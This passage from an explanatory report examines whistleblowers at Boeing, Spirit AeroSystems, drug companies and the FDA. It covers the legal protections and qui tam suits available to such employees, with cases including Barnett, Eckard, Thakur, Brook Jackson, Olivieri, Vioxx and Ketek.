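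Not getting a raise is hard to challenge because the employee may never learn the reason, and the sum may be too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations*, 2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both.

### John Barnett

John Barnett worked for Boeing for 32 years and was a quality manager at its 787 factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. He told managers that sharp metal slivers were falling near wiring for the flight controls, that defective parts had disappeared and might have ended up in aircraft, and that some emergency oxygen systems did not work when tested.

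He also went to the FAA, which confirmed some of his claims in 2017. It found that Boeing could not account for at least 53 defective parts and told the company to correct the problem. Boeing said it had found some faulty oxygen bottles from a supplier and removed them before they reached any aircraft.

In January 2017 Barnett complained to the Labor Department under AIR21 that Boeing had harassed him and blocked his career because of his reports. He retired that year. Boeing denied retaliating. AIR21 limits investigations to 60 days, but his case took about four years to reach a Labor Department judge, and the hearing was due in June 2024.

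John Barnett died in Charleston on 9 March 2024, in a week when lawyers were questioning him under oath about his complaint against Boeing, which had been pending for more than seven years. The county coroner and the city police concluded that he had taken his own life. His family sued Boeing in 2025, arguing that its treatment of him had led to his death, and the company settled that year for at least $50,000.

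### Joshua Dean

Joshua Dean was a quality auditor at Spirit AeroSystems, the Wichita, Kansas, company that built most of the 737's fuselage for Boeing. In October 2022 he told managers that holes were in the wrong places in the aft pressure bulkhead, the dome that seals the cabin at the tail. Spirit fired him in April 2023, saying he had missed a different defect. He believed the company was making him a scapegoat. Boeing and Spirit disclosed the bulkhead problem publicly that August.

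Dean complained to the FAA and filed a complaint about his dismissal with the Labor Department. The FAA told him that an approved safety program had already dealt with his allegations appropriately, but that confidentiality rules prevented the agency from giving details. The answer may have been correct, but it gave him no way to tell.

Dean died in hospital on 30 April 2024, aged 45, after about two weeks of illness. He had influenza B, a drug-resistant bacterial infection and pneumonia. His retaliation complaint was still open. Boeing bought Spirit in December 2025, so the employees who make those fuselages now work for Boeing.

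### Sam Salehpour

Sam Salehpour, a Boeing quality engineer, reported from 2020 onwards that workers were forcing sections of the 787's fuselage together and leaving gaps wider than the permitted five-thousandths of an inch. He feared that the joints would wear out early. He says that managers told him to keep quiet, threatened him and moved him to the 777, where he says he saw workers jumping on parts to line them up. He took his concerns to the FAA in January 2024 and made them public in April.

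Boeing rejected the claims about the 787's structure. It said that no fatigue had been found in the material, either in a test airframe after 165,000 simulated flights, several times the aircraft's expected life, or in inspections of almost 700 aircraft in service.

Salehpour was right that gaps had been a problem, and Boeing had halted deliveries for much of 2021 and 2022 partly because of them. The test results are substantial evidence that the gaps do not make the aircraft unsafe, although Boeing ran the tests itself. The FAA was still investigating his complaint when he testified to the Senate. His claims drew attention again after an Air India 787 crashed in June 2025. The preliminary report described the engines losing their fuel supply after the fuel control switches moved to the cut-off position, which is unrelated to the joints.

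Boeing handled a different 787 report much better. In April 2024 a Boeing employee in South Carolina noticed that colleagues had marked a test of the area where the wings join the body as done without doing it, and told a manager. Boeing informed the FAA, which opened an investigation, and the head of the 787 program praised the employee in a message to staff.

### The hearings and the FAA's findings

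Two Senate committees held hearings on Boeing on 17 April 2024. Members of the expert panel appeared before the Commerce Committee, while Salehpour, Pierson and Jacobsen testified to the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

On 18 June the subcommittee questioned David Calhoun, who had replaced Muilenburg as chief executive and had been on the board when Pierson wrote to it in 2019. Asked about retaliation against employees who speak up, he said, "I know it happens." That morning the subcommittee had published claims by Sam Mohawk, a quality investigator at Renton, that the factory had lost track of hundreds of defective parts and hidden others from the FAA. Boeing said it was reviewing the claims.

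The FAA's administrator, Michael Whitaker, had told senators a few days earlier that the agency had been "too hands-off" before the blowout. The FAA responded to the blowout by capping 737 MAX production at 38 a month and sending inspectors to audit Boeing in Renton and Spirit in Wichita. Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, and Spirit failed seven of 13. Employees evidently noticed the change in attitude, as the FAA received 126 whistleblower reports about Boeing in roughly the first five months of 2024, compared with 11 in all of 2023.

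In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It cited hundreds of quality-system breaches at the two factories. It also found that a Boeing employee outside the ODA unit had pressed a member of the unit to sign off a 737 MAX so that Boeing could deliver it on time, even though the member had decided that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Representatives had described this kind of pressure in the 2016 survey.

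Ryan (2026) reported in September, in *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*, that Boeing had paid the fine. That is about a quarter of the profit that the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated Boeing made on each MAX before the aircraft was grounded.

Meanwhile, the FAA has been giving Boeing back some of its freedom. In 2025 it renewed the company's ODA for three years, let it resume issuing some final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, and raised the 737 MAX production limit to 42 a month. The Transportation Department's inspector general is examining how the FAA supervises Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to the German trade report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. As output rises, Boeing's safety chief, Don Ruhmann, plans to rely on staying close to the factory floor and protecting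 staff who report concerns, according to *Boeing-Sicherheitschef will Beschäftigte beim Melden von Bedenken schützen*.

### Protecting people and acting on warnings

A stronger law against retaliation would have done little for Pierson's warning. He kept his job until he chose to leave, and his warning reached the head of the 737 program, the chief executive's lawyers and the board. Campbell and the others could have stopped the production line or sent someone independent to inspect it, but no law required them to do either. Even within the FAA, managers turned down a specialist who wanted a steel box around the 787's battery.

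In Barnett's case, by contrast, the FAA looked into the missing parts and confirmed that they were missing, so at least one of his warnings had an effect. But the remedy for him as an employee failed, because the Labor Department had not decided his claim after seven years. The FAA also agreed with Bickeboeller, who says he lost his role anyway. Dean's case may be similar, but nobody ever ruled on why Spirit dismissed him.

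Nobody is known to have punished the representatives who asked about MCAS in 2015 and 2016, and the FAA never received their questions, so it could not act on them. A law like AIR21 would not have helped, because the representatives had no complaint to make. They needed a rule requiring them to pass on safety doubts, or at least an FAA engineer they could call without going through Boeing.

Fear of retaliation keeps people from reporting, and so does doubt that anyone will act. Almost half of the FAA staff who answered the agency's survey doubted that anyone would address a safety concern, and a guarantee against retaliation would not remove that doubt.

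## What protects a drug company employee who reports a danger?

Someone who reports forged test results at an American drug factory may have no statute under which to complain of retaliation. John Barnett had one, though he waited seven years for a decision on his complaint against Boeing. The main law on drug safety, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, prohibits dozens of acts, such as shipping contaminated drugs or turning an inspector away, but it does not prohibit companies from dismissing employees who report them. The FDA licenses medicines much as the NRC licenses reactors, but it has no equivalent of the NRC's Rule 50.7, so it cannot fine a drug company for retaliation.

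Congress has filled this gap for food, which the same statute covers. In January 2011, after outbreaks including a deadly one of salmonella in peanut products, it added a section protecting employees of businesses that make, pack, transport, store or import food. Under the U.S. Code's *Employee protections*, a worker may report a suspected violation to the employer, the federal government or a state attorney general, and may refuse a task she reasonably believes is illegal. Reports made as part of her job are also protected, so food inspectors avoid the dispute that divided the appeals courts over nuclear inspectors in the 1980s.

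A food worker has 180 days to file a retaliation complaint with the Labor Department and need only show that her report was a contributing factor in the retaliation. As in aviation, an order to give her the job back takes effect even if the employer objects. As in nuclear power, she can take her case to federal court if the department does not decide it in time. No employment contract can waive these rights.

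Suppose a technician at a baby cereal factory and another at an eye ointment factory each discover that a colleague has faked the bacterial counts for a batch. Each emails her boss and loses her job the following week. The cereal technician has a claim under the 2011 section, but the ointment technician has to find another law. Which laws apply to her depends on who owns the factory, which state it is in and who pays for the ointment.

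The 2011 section may protect some drug workers through a loophole. It covers reports about violations of any part of the statute, including its drug provisions, as long as the employer is in the food business. OSHA's *FSMA Desk Aid* applies the section to "any entity" engaged in that business. A company that makes both infant formula and medicines would seem to qualify, so a worker on its drug side could argue that the section covers her. Any such coverage is probably an accident of drafting, and it would not extend to people at companies that make only drugs.

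### Laws that might fit

State law can protect such an employee, and a drug company case helped to create that protection in New Jersey, where much of the industry is based. In 1975 Grace Pierce, a doctor who directed research at Ortho Pharmaceutical, opposed testing a liquid diarrhoea medicine on people. The medicine was meant for infants, among others, and contained a lot of saccharin, which scientists then suspected of causing cancer. The company took her off the project and she resigned. In 1980 the state's Supreme Court held that employees could sue if their employer dismissed them for reasons contrary to a clear public policy, but it rejected Pierce's claim. The court saw the dispute as a disagreement over medical judgement, and reasoned that the FDA would have had to clear the trial before anyone took the drug.

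New Jersey went further in 1986, with a statute protecting employees who report or refuse to join in conduct they reasonably believe is illegal or at odds with public policy on health or safety. They have a year to sue. The general rule in Texas protects only employees dismissed for refusing to commit a crime, so the ointment technician might not be protected there.

If her employer is a listed company, she can seek protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the law under which Trevor Murray sued UBS. It protects reports of certain kinds of fraud, such as deceiving investors. Her email about bacterial counts would qualify only if she reasonably believed the company was committing such fraud, for example by hiding the contamination from its shareholders. That is harder to argue at a very large company, where one bad batch of ointment may not affect the share price.

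Another federal law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but only if their employer is a government contractor or subcontractor. Complaints go to the inspector general of the agency concerned.

The best-known drug cases have come under the False Claims Act, which Congress passed in 1863 against suppliers who cheated the Union Army. It applies to drug companies because Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurers for older and poorer Americans, pay for many medicines. A company that causes the government to pay a false claim can owe three times the loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each claim. The law also protects employees from retaliation, but its terms differ from those of the food workers' protection in almost every respect.

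| | Food workers, 2011 section | False Claims Act retaliation clause |
|---|---|---|
| What the report must concern | Any violation of the food and drug statute | Fraud on the government |
| Test | Contributing factor | In most courts, the punishment would not have happened without the report |
| Where the case starts | OSHA | Federal court |
| Deadline | 180 days | Three years |
| Back pay | Wages lost | Twice the wages lost |

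The harder test in the right-hand column matters especially in New Jersey and Pennsylvania. The Third Circuit, which covers both states, adopted it in 2018 in a case against the drug company CSL Behring. Under this test, an employer wins if it would probably have dismissed the person anyway.

The top row describes the greater obstacle for someone worried about safety. The clause should protect the ointment technician if she writes that Medicaid is paying for batches the company knows are bad, but it may not if she writes only that somebody could lose an eye from the ointment.

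### How a qui tam suit works

The relator files her complaint in federal court under seal, meaning the court keeps it secret, and gives the government a copy with her evidence. She does not serve it on the company. The statute sets the seal at 60 days, but judges extend it for good cause, and in large drug cases it can last for years. The Justice Department investigates during this time, sometimes before the company knows about the lawsuit.

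The department then decides whether to join. If it does, it runs the case and the relator receives 15 to 25 per cent of what the government recovers. If it declines, she may continue alone, and she receives 25 to 30 per cent because she bears the cost and most of the risk. In both cases, a company that loses also pays her reasonable legal costs. Relators have started more False Claims Act cases than the government every year since 1995, according to the law firm Troutman, and the government declines to join most of theirs.

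Some whistleblowers who sue on the government's behalf win even when the government doesn't join the case. Two sales representatives sued Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson company, in 2012 over its marketing of HIV drugs, and a New Jersey jury found for them. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) reports an award of $1.64 billion. Most of that is penalties, which add up quickly when each prescription can be a separate claim. Janssen has appealed.

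Even after declining to join a whistleblower's suit, the government still controls the claims, as Willett (2026) explained for the Fifth Circuit in *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. The Justice Department can join later if it shows good cause, and can then ask the judge to dismiss the suit over the objection of the whistleblower (the "relator"), who is entitled only to notice and a hearing.

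### What a $100 million recovery is worth

Suppose Medicare and Medicaid spent $50 million on ointment with invented test results. The company could owe $150 million plus penalties at trial, but it settles for $100 million. The technician who reported the fraud would receive $15 million to $25 million if the government had joined the lawsuit, and $25 million to $30 million if it had not.

If the government joins the employee's lawsuit and she is awarded 20 per cent of a $100 million settlement, she receives $20 million, or $12 million before tax if her lawyer takes 40 per cent. She could receive less, because the states pay for part of Medicaid. If $30 million of the settlement belonged to them, the federal law would give her 20 per cent of the other $70 million, which is $14 million before the lawyer's fee. Anything more would have to come from the states under their own laws. A criminal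 fine on top of the settlement would not increase her share.

She would also receive none of this until the case ended. If the case took seven years and she could not find work after losing a job that paid $100,000 a year, she would have missed $700,000 in pay by then, and she would recover none of it if she lost.

### David Franklin and Neurontin

In December 1993 the FDA approved Neurontin as an add-on treatment for epilepsy. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, known as off-label use, but the company may not promote it for those conditions. In the spring of 1996 David Franklin, a biologist, left a research post in Boston to join Parke-Davis, the part of Warner-Lambert that sold Neurontin. As a medical liaison, he was supposed to answer doctors' scientific questions, but he found that the company expected him to talk doctors into prescribing Neurontin for pain, bipolar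 disorder and other unapproved uses, often at doses above the approved maximum.

Franklin left after about four months and filed a qui tam suit in August 1996. Medicaid generally did not cover these uses, so he argued that the company had caused doctors and pharmacists to submit false claims. The theory was untried, and the court kept the case sealed for more than three years. Pfizer bought Warner-Lambert in 2000. In May 2004 Warner-Lambert pleaded guilty to two felonies and agreed to pay $430 million, including a $240 million criminal fine. Franklin received about $24.6 million from the civil part.

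Neurontin's sales rose from under $100 million in 1995 to about $2.7 billion in 2003, mostly from off-label prescriptions. The FDA's criminal investigators worked on the case, but the agency rightly left the drug on the market because it helped people with epilepsy. The company's own trial in bipolar disorder, published in 2000, had found that a placebo worked better than Neurontin. Before 2004, little protected bipolar patients from being prescribed the drug unless their doctor had read that trial. In 2008 the FDA warned that Neurontin and other epilepsy drugs roughly doubled the risk of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, from about two patients in a thousand to about four. That warning was based on pooled trials of 11 drugs, and Franklin's suit played no part in it.

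### Cheryl Eckard and the Cidra factory

Cheryl Eckard was a quality manager at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). In July 2002 the FDA sent the company a warning letter about its factory at Cidra, Puerto Rico, and the next month GSK sent her there to help fix the problems. She found that the factory was mixing different drugs or strengths in the same bottle and that bacteria had contaminated an ointment for skin infections. She urged her managers to stop shipping and to tell the FDA. GSK made her redundant in May 2003. She contacted its compliance department and telephoned the chief executive, who did not take the call. In August she went to the FDA's office in San Juan, and in February 2004 she filed her suit.

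In March 2005 US marshals seized stocks of two Cidra products. Tablets of Paxil CR, an antidepressant, could split, leaving a piece with no active drug. Some tablets of Avandamet, a diabetes drug, contained the wrong dose. The FDA said it knew of no harm to patients and advised them to keep taking both. The following month GSK accepted a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to repair the factory. It closed the factory in 2009.

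In October 2010 a GSK subsidiary pleaded guilty and the company paid $750 million, $600 million of it to settle the civil claims. Eckard received about $96 million, or 22 per cent of the federal government's share. The FDA already knew about problems at Cidra before she worked on it. She could add that the repairs were failing, which an inspector would have had to come back to find out.

### Dinesh Thakur and Ranbaxy

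Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, sold cheap generic medicines around the world, including AIDS drugs for Africa. Dinesh Thakur, an engineer, managed its research data. In August 2004, after an outside audit found problems at a laboratory the company used, his boss, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to check what Ranbaxy had told regulators. Thakur's team found invented or missing data behind more than 200 products in more than 40 countries. Kumar took the findings to members of the board and soon resigned. Thakur left in April 2005.

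In August 2005 Thakur wrote to the FDA under a false name. The agency inspected two of Ranbaxy's Indian factories in February 2006, sent a warning letter in June, and searched the company's New Jersey offices in February 2007. Thakur filed his qui tam suit that April. The FDA did not bar more than 30 of the two factories' drugs from the United States until September 2008. It exempted one antiviral because Ranbaxy was the only supplier. As it had with Cidra, the FDA said it had no evidence of harm.

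In November 2011, while the criminal investigation was still open, the FDA approved Ranbaxy's generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, made at a factory in New Jersey. A year later the company recalled dozens of batches because some might contain tiny glass particles. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty to seven felonies in May 2013 and paid $500 million, and Thakur received about $48.6 million of that.

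| | Franklin | Eckard | Thakur |
|---|---|---|---|
| First went to the government | August 1996 | August 2003 | August 2005 |
| FDA kept suspect drugs from patients | Never; the drug was sound for epilepsy | March 2005, after 19 months | September 2008, after 37 months |
| Settlement | May 2004 | October 2010 | May 2013 |
| Time from report to settlement | 7 years 9 months | 7 years 2 months | 7 years 9 months |

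Protecting patients at Cidra and Ranbaxy did not depend on the qui tam suits. Eckard and Thakur both told the FDA directly before they sued, Thakur 20 months before, and the FDA could have carried out the seizure and the import ban without the suits. The suits brought in money, gave prosecutors evidence, and paid the relators for the risk they had taken, long after it had passed.

### Danger without fraud

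The three relators could sue because the government had already paid for the drugs. A scientist who thinks a drug in early trials is harming volunteers has no false claim to sue over, because nobody has yet billed Medicare for it. Grace Pierce would have been in that position. The law also does not apply to a company that sincerely misjudged a risk, because the claim must be knowingly or recklessly false.

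FDA approval makes these suits even harder to win. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that a falsehood must be material to the government's decision to pay, and that continued payment with full knowledge of the facts is strong evidence that it was not. The defendant therefore has a very good argument if the FDA has heard the allegation and left the drug on sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber files coalition amicus brief urging Third Circuit to affirm dismissal* (2024) made industry's broader case against a suit that could succeed only by overriding the FDA's approval decisions. The objection has some merit, because a jury is a poor judge of whether a drug should be on the market. But the FDA depends on the company's data, which the whistleblower in such a suit usually alleges were false.

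### Brook Jackson and the vaccine trial

In July 2020 the Defense Department agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine, if the FDA authorised or approved it. Pfizer tested the vaccine on 43,661 people at about 160 sites. Ventavia Research Group ran three of those sites, in Texas, with about 1,500 participants.

Ventavia hired Brook Jackson as a regional director on 8 September 2020. The trial judge, Truncale (2023), summarised her allegations in *United States of America ex rel. Brooks Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*. She says she saw staff vaccinate people before recording their consent, dilute some doses wrongly, fail to report side effects and alter records. She also says that papers showing who had received the placebo were in about 1,200 participants' charts, where staff who were not supposed to know could read them. No court has tested these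 allegations.

Jackson reported problems almost daily and recommended that Ventavia stop enrolling people, which it did on 17 September. On 25 September she called the FDA's hotline. Ventavia dismissed her that day, saying she was "not a good fit", and resumed enrolment the next business day. The FDA later spoke to her for several hours. The agency authorised the vaccine on 11 December, after the trial had found it 95 per cent effective. The medical journal *The BMJ* reported in 2021 that the FDA had inspected nine of the trial's sites, none of them Ventavia's.

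She filed a qui tam suit in January 2021 against Pfizer, Ventavia and Icon, the company that managed the sites. The government declined to join a year later. In March 2023 the judge dismissed the suit, then let her file a new version, which alleged that the defendants had obtained the FDA's authorisation by fraud. In March 2024 the government asked to join after all, in order to end the case. FindLaw's *United States of America ex rel. Brook Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* reproduces the order that granted the request and lists four reasons the government gave:

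- It doubted the merits, because the FDA had known of her allegations about Ventavia before it authorised the vaccine.
- It had continuing access to data on the vaccine and read them differently.
- Discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over documents, would burden it heavily.
- It did not want to spend money on a case at odds with its public health policy.

The first reason is a strong answer to the fraud claim. Ventavia's participants were also only about 3.4 per cent of the total, so leaving them all out would hardly have changed a result as clear as 95 per cent. But neither point answers her complaint of September 2020, which was largely about the safety of the participants she dealt with. The fourth reason would apply to any relator whose claims embarrass a government program, whether or not they are true. The judge did not have to weigh it closely, because the Supreme Court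 had ruled in 2023 that a court should nearly always grant the government's request to dismiss if the government gives a reasonable argument.

Her retaliation claim failed separately, for a reason that could also defeat a claim by the ointment technician. The judge ruled that the False Claims Act did not protect her reports because she had complained about participants' safety, the trial's rules and patients' privacy, but not about fraud against the government. He let her plead the claim again, but found that the new version added no new facts. If she had worked for a cereal maker and reported violations of FDA rules there, both her emails to managers and her call to the hotline would have been protected, and her employer would have had difficulty explaining why it dismissed her on the day of the call. After dismissing her federal claims, the judge declined to decide her claim under a Texas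 health law.

On 13 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of all the federal claims. Jackson has until 28 December to ask for a rehearing and until 11 February 2027 to petition the Supreme Court.

### Are qui tam suits constitutional?

Some defendants argue that Congress had no right to let private people sue for the government, in what are called qui tam suits. Article II of the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must take care that the laws are faithfully executed, and it requires "officers of the United States" to be properly appointed. In 2023, Justices Clarence Thomas, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett said there were "substantial arguments" that qui tam suits violate Article II.

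In 2024 Kathryn Mizelle, a federal judge in Florida, became the first judge since those remarks to dismiss a suit on this ground. In *Zafirov*, a case about a medical group, she held that relators exercise enough government power to be officers but are not validly appointed. The Eleventh Circuit reversed her ruling on 1 September 2026. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, the court reasoned that an officer holds a continuing position, while a relator's role is personal and ends with the case. The court sent the arguments about the president's executive power back to the trial court.

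Four other appeals courts had already upheld the False Claims Act's qui tam provisions, and the defendants had until 30 November to petition the Supreme Court, according to Holland & Knight (2026). In May, the Court declined to hear a similar challenge in a case against the drug company Eli Lilly. The Trump administration has defended qui tam suits, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of False Claims Act Qui Tam Provisions*, and new cases continue as before.

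Two more appeals raise the question. The Third Circuit heard Janssen's in March 2026 and then referred it for mediation, so a ruling is not close. The other, over a Texas medical practice's Medicare bills, is before the Fifth Circuit, which upheld qui tam suits in 2001, though two of its judges have recently expressed doubts.

Jackson's defeat may help the law survive, because the easier it is for the government to end a relator's suit, the harder it is to argue that relators have taken over the president's job. But this power also lets the government drop a case for policy reasons after a whistleblower has spent years on it.

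If the Supreme Court struck the provisions down, the Justice Department could still sue drug companies, and the retaliation clause would probably survive because it gives the employee a claim of her own. But few lawyers could afford to spend seven years on a case like Eckard's without a share of the recovery.

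## What happened when researchers and FDA scientists raised doubts about drugs?

Dinesh Thakur found invented data at Ranbaxy, and anyone with access to the records could have confirmed it. Many warnings about medicines are harder to settle. A researcher may see a worrying pattern in a few dozen patients, while other competent researchers look at the same numbers and disagree. If nobody has broken a rule or cheated the government, the False Claims Act and most other whistleblower laws offer the researcher little help.

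### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

People with thalassemia, an inherited blood disease, need regular transfusions, which leave iron in the body. Over the years the iron damages the heart and liver. In the early 1990s the standard treatment was deferoxamine, which patients had to infuse under the skin for hours most nights. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, was studying deferiprone, a possible replacement that patients could swallow.

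In April 1993 she and a colleague, Gideon Koren, signed a contract with the drug company Apotex for a randomised trial comparing the two drugs. Apotex also supported her older, long-term study of patients taking deferiprone. The 1993 contract let Apotex control the release of trial data until a year after the trial ended. The University of Toronto's policy allowed such clauses, according to *The Olivieri Report* (2001), the findings of an inquiry set up by the Canadian Association of University Teachers.

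Early in 1996 Olivieri saw in the long-term study that the drug was losing its effect in some patients, so iron could build up again. She told Apotex that the patients needed to know. Apotex disagreed with her reading of the data, but the hospital's research ethics board told her to inform the patients. On 24 May Apotex ended both trials and warned her of legal action if she told patients or anyone else about the risk. The contract for the long-term study contained no confidentiality clause.

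Apotex later agreed to keep supplying the drug to patients who seemed to benefit. In February 1997 Olivieri identified a possible second risk, that deferiprone was worsening liver scarring. She told her patients and the regulators despite further legal warnings, and began moving the patients back to deferoxamine. She published her results in August 1998. Scarring had progressed in five of the 14 deferiprone patients she could assess, and in none of 12 on deferoxamine.

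Apotex argued that this was a scientific disagreement and that it could not let patients receive information it thought wrong. The inquiry answered that people in a trial have agreed to take certain risks, and if the investigator has reasonable grounds to suspect a new one, their consent is no longer informed until she tells them. This applied whether or not later studies would prove Olivieri right.

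### What the hospital did

The university and Apotex had been discussing a large donation since 1991. In the spring of 1998 they agreed in principle on $20 million for the university and $10 million for its teaching hospitals. University officials acknowledged that Apotex was acting inappropriately, but did little beyond asking it to stop. Olivieri's lawyers came from a doctors' mutual defence association, whose job was to limit her personal liability, not to defend the right to publish.

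After the dispute became public in August 1998, the hospital repeated Apotex's criticisms of Olivieri's work without giving her a chance to reply. It then appointed Arnold Naimark of the University of Manitoba to review the affair. Olivieri and her supporters objected to how the hospital had set up the review and refused to take part. Naimark concluded that she had failed to report the liver risk to the ethics board. The later inquiry found that she had no such duty, because Apotex had already ended the trials and the patients were receiving the drug under an emergency access program.

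In January 1999 the hospital removed her as director of its program for inherited blood diseases and told her and three colleagues not to discuss their concerns publicly. Scientists abroad and the teachers' association protested, and within three weeks the university's president had brokered an agreement that restored her authority and promised financial help if Apotex sued. But in April 2000 the hospital referred new allegations about her treatment of patients to Ontario's medical regulator. Two weeks earlier it had disciplined Koren, one of the main witnesses against her, for sending anonymous letters attacking her and her supporters and for lying about it until DNA evidence identified him.

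The inquiry cleared her in October 2001, and the medical regulator did the same that December. The teachers' association, CAUT, sponsored the inquiry and had taken her side in 1999, so it was not neutral. But CAUT's *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* describes three unpaid committee members who had insisted on guarantees of independence, and they had documents that Naimark had not seen.

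None of this established whether deferiprone was a bad drug. A 2002 study of biopsies from 56 patients found no worsening of liver scarring, and later trials suggested that deferiprone removes iron from the heart better than deferoxamine. This mattered because heart damage was the main cause of death in thalassemia. Europe had licensed deferiprone in 1999 for patients who could not use deferoxamine, and the FDA approved it in 2011 for those whose existing treatment was not working well enough. Olivieri has remained critical of the drug, and in 2019 she and two colleagues reported that it had often failed to control liver iron in Toronto patients and that some had suffered serious side effects.

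Under NRC rules, a nuclear company cannot use a contract to discourage workers from reporting hazards to the agency. The University of Toronto changed its policy in 2001 so that contracts could no longer stop researchers from disclosing risks to patients.

### Betty Dong's thyroid study

Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco, signed a contract in 1988 to compare Synthroid, the leading thyroid medicine, with three competing products. Synthroid's maker paid for the study, and the contract barred her from publishing without the company's written consent. She gave each of 24 patients all four products in turn and found that they worked equally well. She sent the company the results in 1990.

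Boots, which owned Synthroid at the time, spent the next four years attacking the study. According to *Thyroid Storm*, a 1997 account by Drummond Rennie, a deputy editor of the medical journal *JAMA*, the university asked Boots for specific allegations to investigate and received none. *JAMA* accepted the paper, but Dong withdrew it in January 1995, shortly before it was due to appear, because the company threatened to sue. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in 1996, and a former health secretary, Louis Sullivan, helped negotiate publication, according to Pink Sheet's *Synthroid Dong Study "Lessons Learned"* (1997). The paper appeared in April 1997.

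Dong and her colleagues had estimated that switching to the cheaper products could save up to $356 million a year, so the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) put the cost of the delay at more than $2 billion. This figure is an upper limit, since many patients would have stayed with Synthroid anyway. The delay did not endanger patients, while Olivieri's patients might have been in danger, but in both cases the sponsor could point to a contract the researcher had signed. An anti-retaliation law would not have voided either contract. Only a rule about what such contracts may contain would have helped.

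### David Graham and Vioxx

Scientists at a regulator don't need a sponsor's permission to raise doubts about a drug, but they do answer to managers. David Graham had worked on drug safety at the FDA for 20 years when he led a study of Vioxx, Merck's arthritis painkiller. The study used the records of 1.39 million patients of the health provider Kaiser Permanente, 26,748 of whom had taken Vioxx. KFF Health News' *FDA Silenced Expert on Safety Warnings for Vioxx, Sen. Grassley Says* reports that the study found that high doses tripled the risk of heart attack and sudden cardiac death.

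Graham wanted to present this at a conference in August 2004 and recommend that nobody prescribe the high dose. He later told the Senate that managers had pressed him to change his conclusions and threatened to stop him from presenting them. On 30 September Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide after its own trial, in people with a history of colon polyps, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among those taking the drug as among those taking a placebo.

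At a Senate hearing on 18 November, Graham said the FDA was "virtually incapable of protecting America". His draft report had estimated that Vioxx caused nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States, but he told the senators that 88,000 to 139,000 was more realistic. HealthDay's *FDA, Drug Industry Under Fire on Safety* (2004) quotes a figure of up to 160,000, including strokes.

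The range is wide because small differences in the assumed risk have a large effect when millions of people take a drug. Suppose 10 million people take it for a year and 100,000 of them would have had a heart attack without it. If the drug raises the risk by 30 per cent, it causes 30,000 extra heart attacks, and if it doubles the risk, it causes 100,000. Graham's lower figure came from the Kaiser records, and his higher ones from the greater risks seen in Merck's trials.

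Sandra Kweder, a deputy director at the FDA's drug centre, defended the agency at the same hearing, saying it had kept studying the heart risk and had added it to the label in 2002. Officials also complained that Graham had bypassed the agency's internal review before sending his study to a journal. California Healthline's *FDA Researcher Who Raised Concerns About Vioxx, Other Medications Feared Losing Job* retells a *Washington Post* report that some managers had anonymously telephoned a whistleblower support group to discredit him.

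Merck's trial confirmed the danger Graham had warned about. In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee, which by then had all the evidence, still voted 17 to 15 that the drug could be sold, but Merck never brought it back. Graham kept his job.

### Ketek

FDA scientists had a harder fight over the antibiotic Ketek. Early data suggested it might harm the liver, so the FDA asked the manufacturer, Aventis, for a large safety study. Aventis enrolled about 24,000 patients through more than 1,800 doctors. One of the doctors, Anne Kirkman Campbell in Alabama, went to prison after signing up more than 400 people and inventing most of their data.

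FDA investigators had found serious problems with a study of the antibiotic Ketek by January 2003, when an advisory committee met to consider the drug. FDA managers presented the study's results without mentioning the problems, and the committee recommended approval. A week before the FDA approved Ketek in April 2004, its investigators concluded that the study was unreliable. The agency relied instead on reports of side effects from countries where the drug was already on sale. Doctors file such reports voluntarily, so many cases go unrecorded. FDA managers and reviewers later told Senate staff that they could not name another new antibiotic whose safety review had rested mainly on such reports.

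By 2006 some patients taking Ketek had suffered liver failure, and some had died. On 16 June Graham urged the FDA to withdraw the drug, writing that "we're flying blind as far as safety goes". Fierce Healthcare's *FDA officials worried over Ketek* names three other officials with serious reservations, including David Ross, one of the main reviewers. Ross resigned that November. FDAnews' *Ketek Fallout May Be Just the Beginning of Drug Review Scrutiny* reports that he told an advisory committee in December that superiors pressured reviewers and discouraged dissent, which the agency denied.

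On 12 February 2007, the day before a House subcommittee hearing on drug safety, the FDA withdrew its approval of Ketek for sinus infections and bronchitis, leaving pneumonia as its only approved use. Ross testified that the commissioner, Andrew von Eschenbach, had compared the FDA to a football team at a 2006 meeting and warned that people who took the dispute outside the agency would be "traded". Von Eschenbach testified in March and defended the agency's approach to drug safety. Soreth, Cox and colleagues, all FDA managers, argued in *Ketek* (2007), a reply to an article by Ross, that they had not relied on the discredited study when they approved the drug.

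The managers' defence reasonably answers the charge that they approved a drug on forged data, but it does not explain why the advisory committee heard the study's results without being told of the doubts about them. The FDA said it could not discuss an open investigation in public. It could still have left the study out or postponed the meeting.

### Protection for federal scientists

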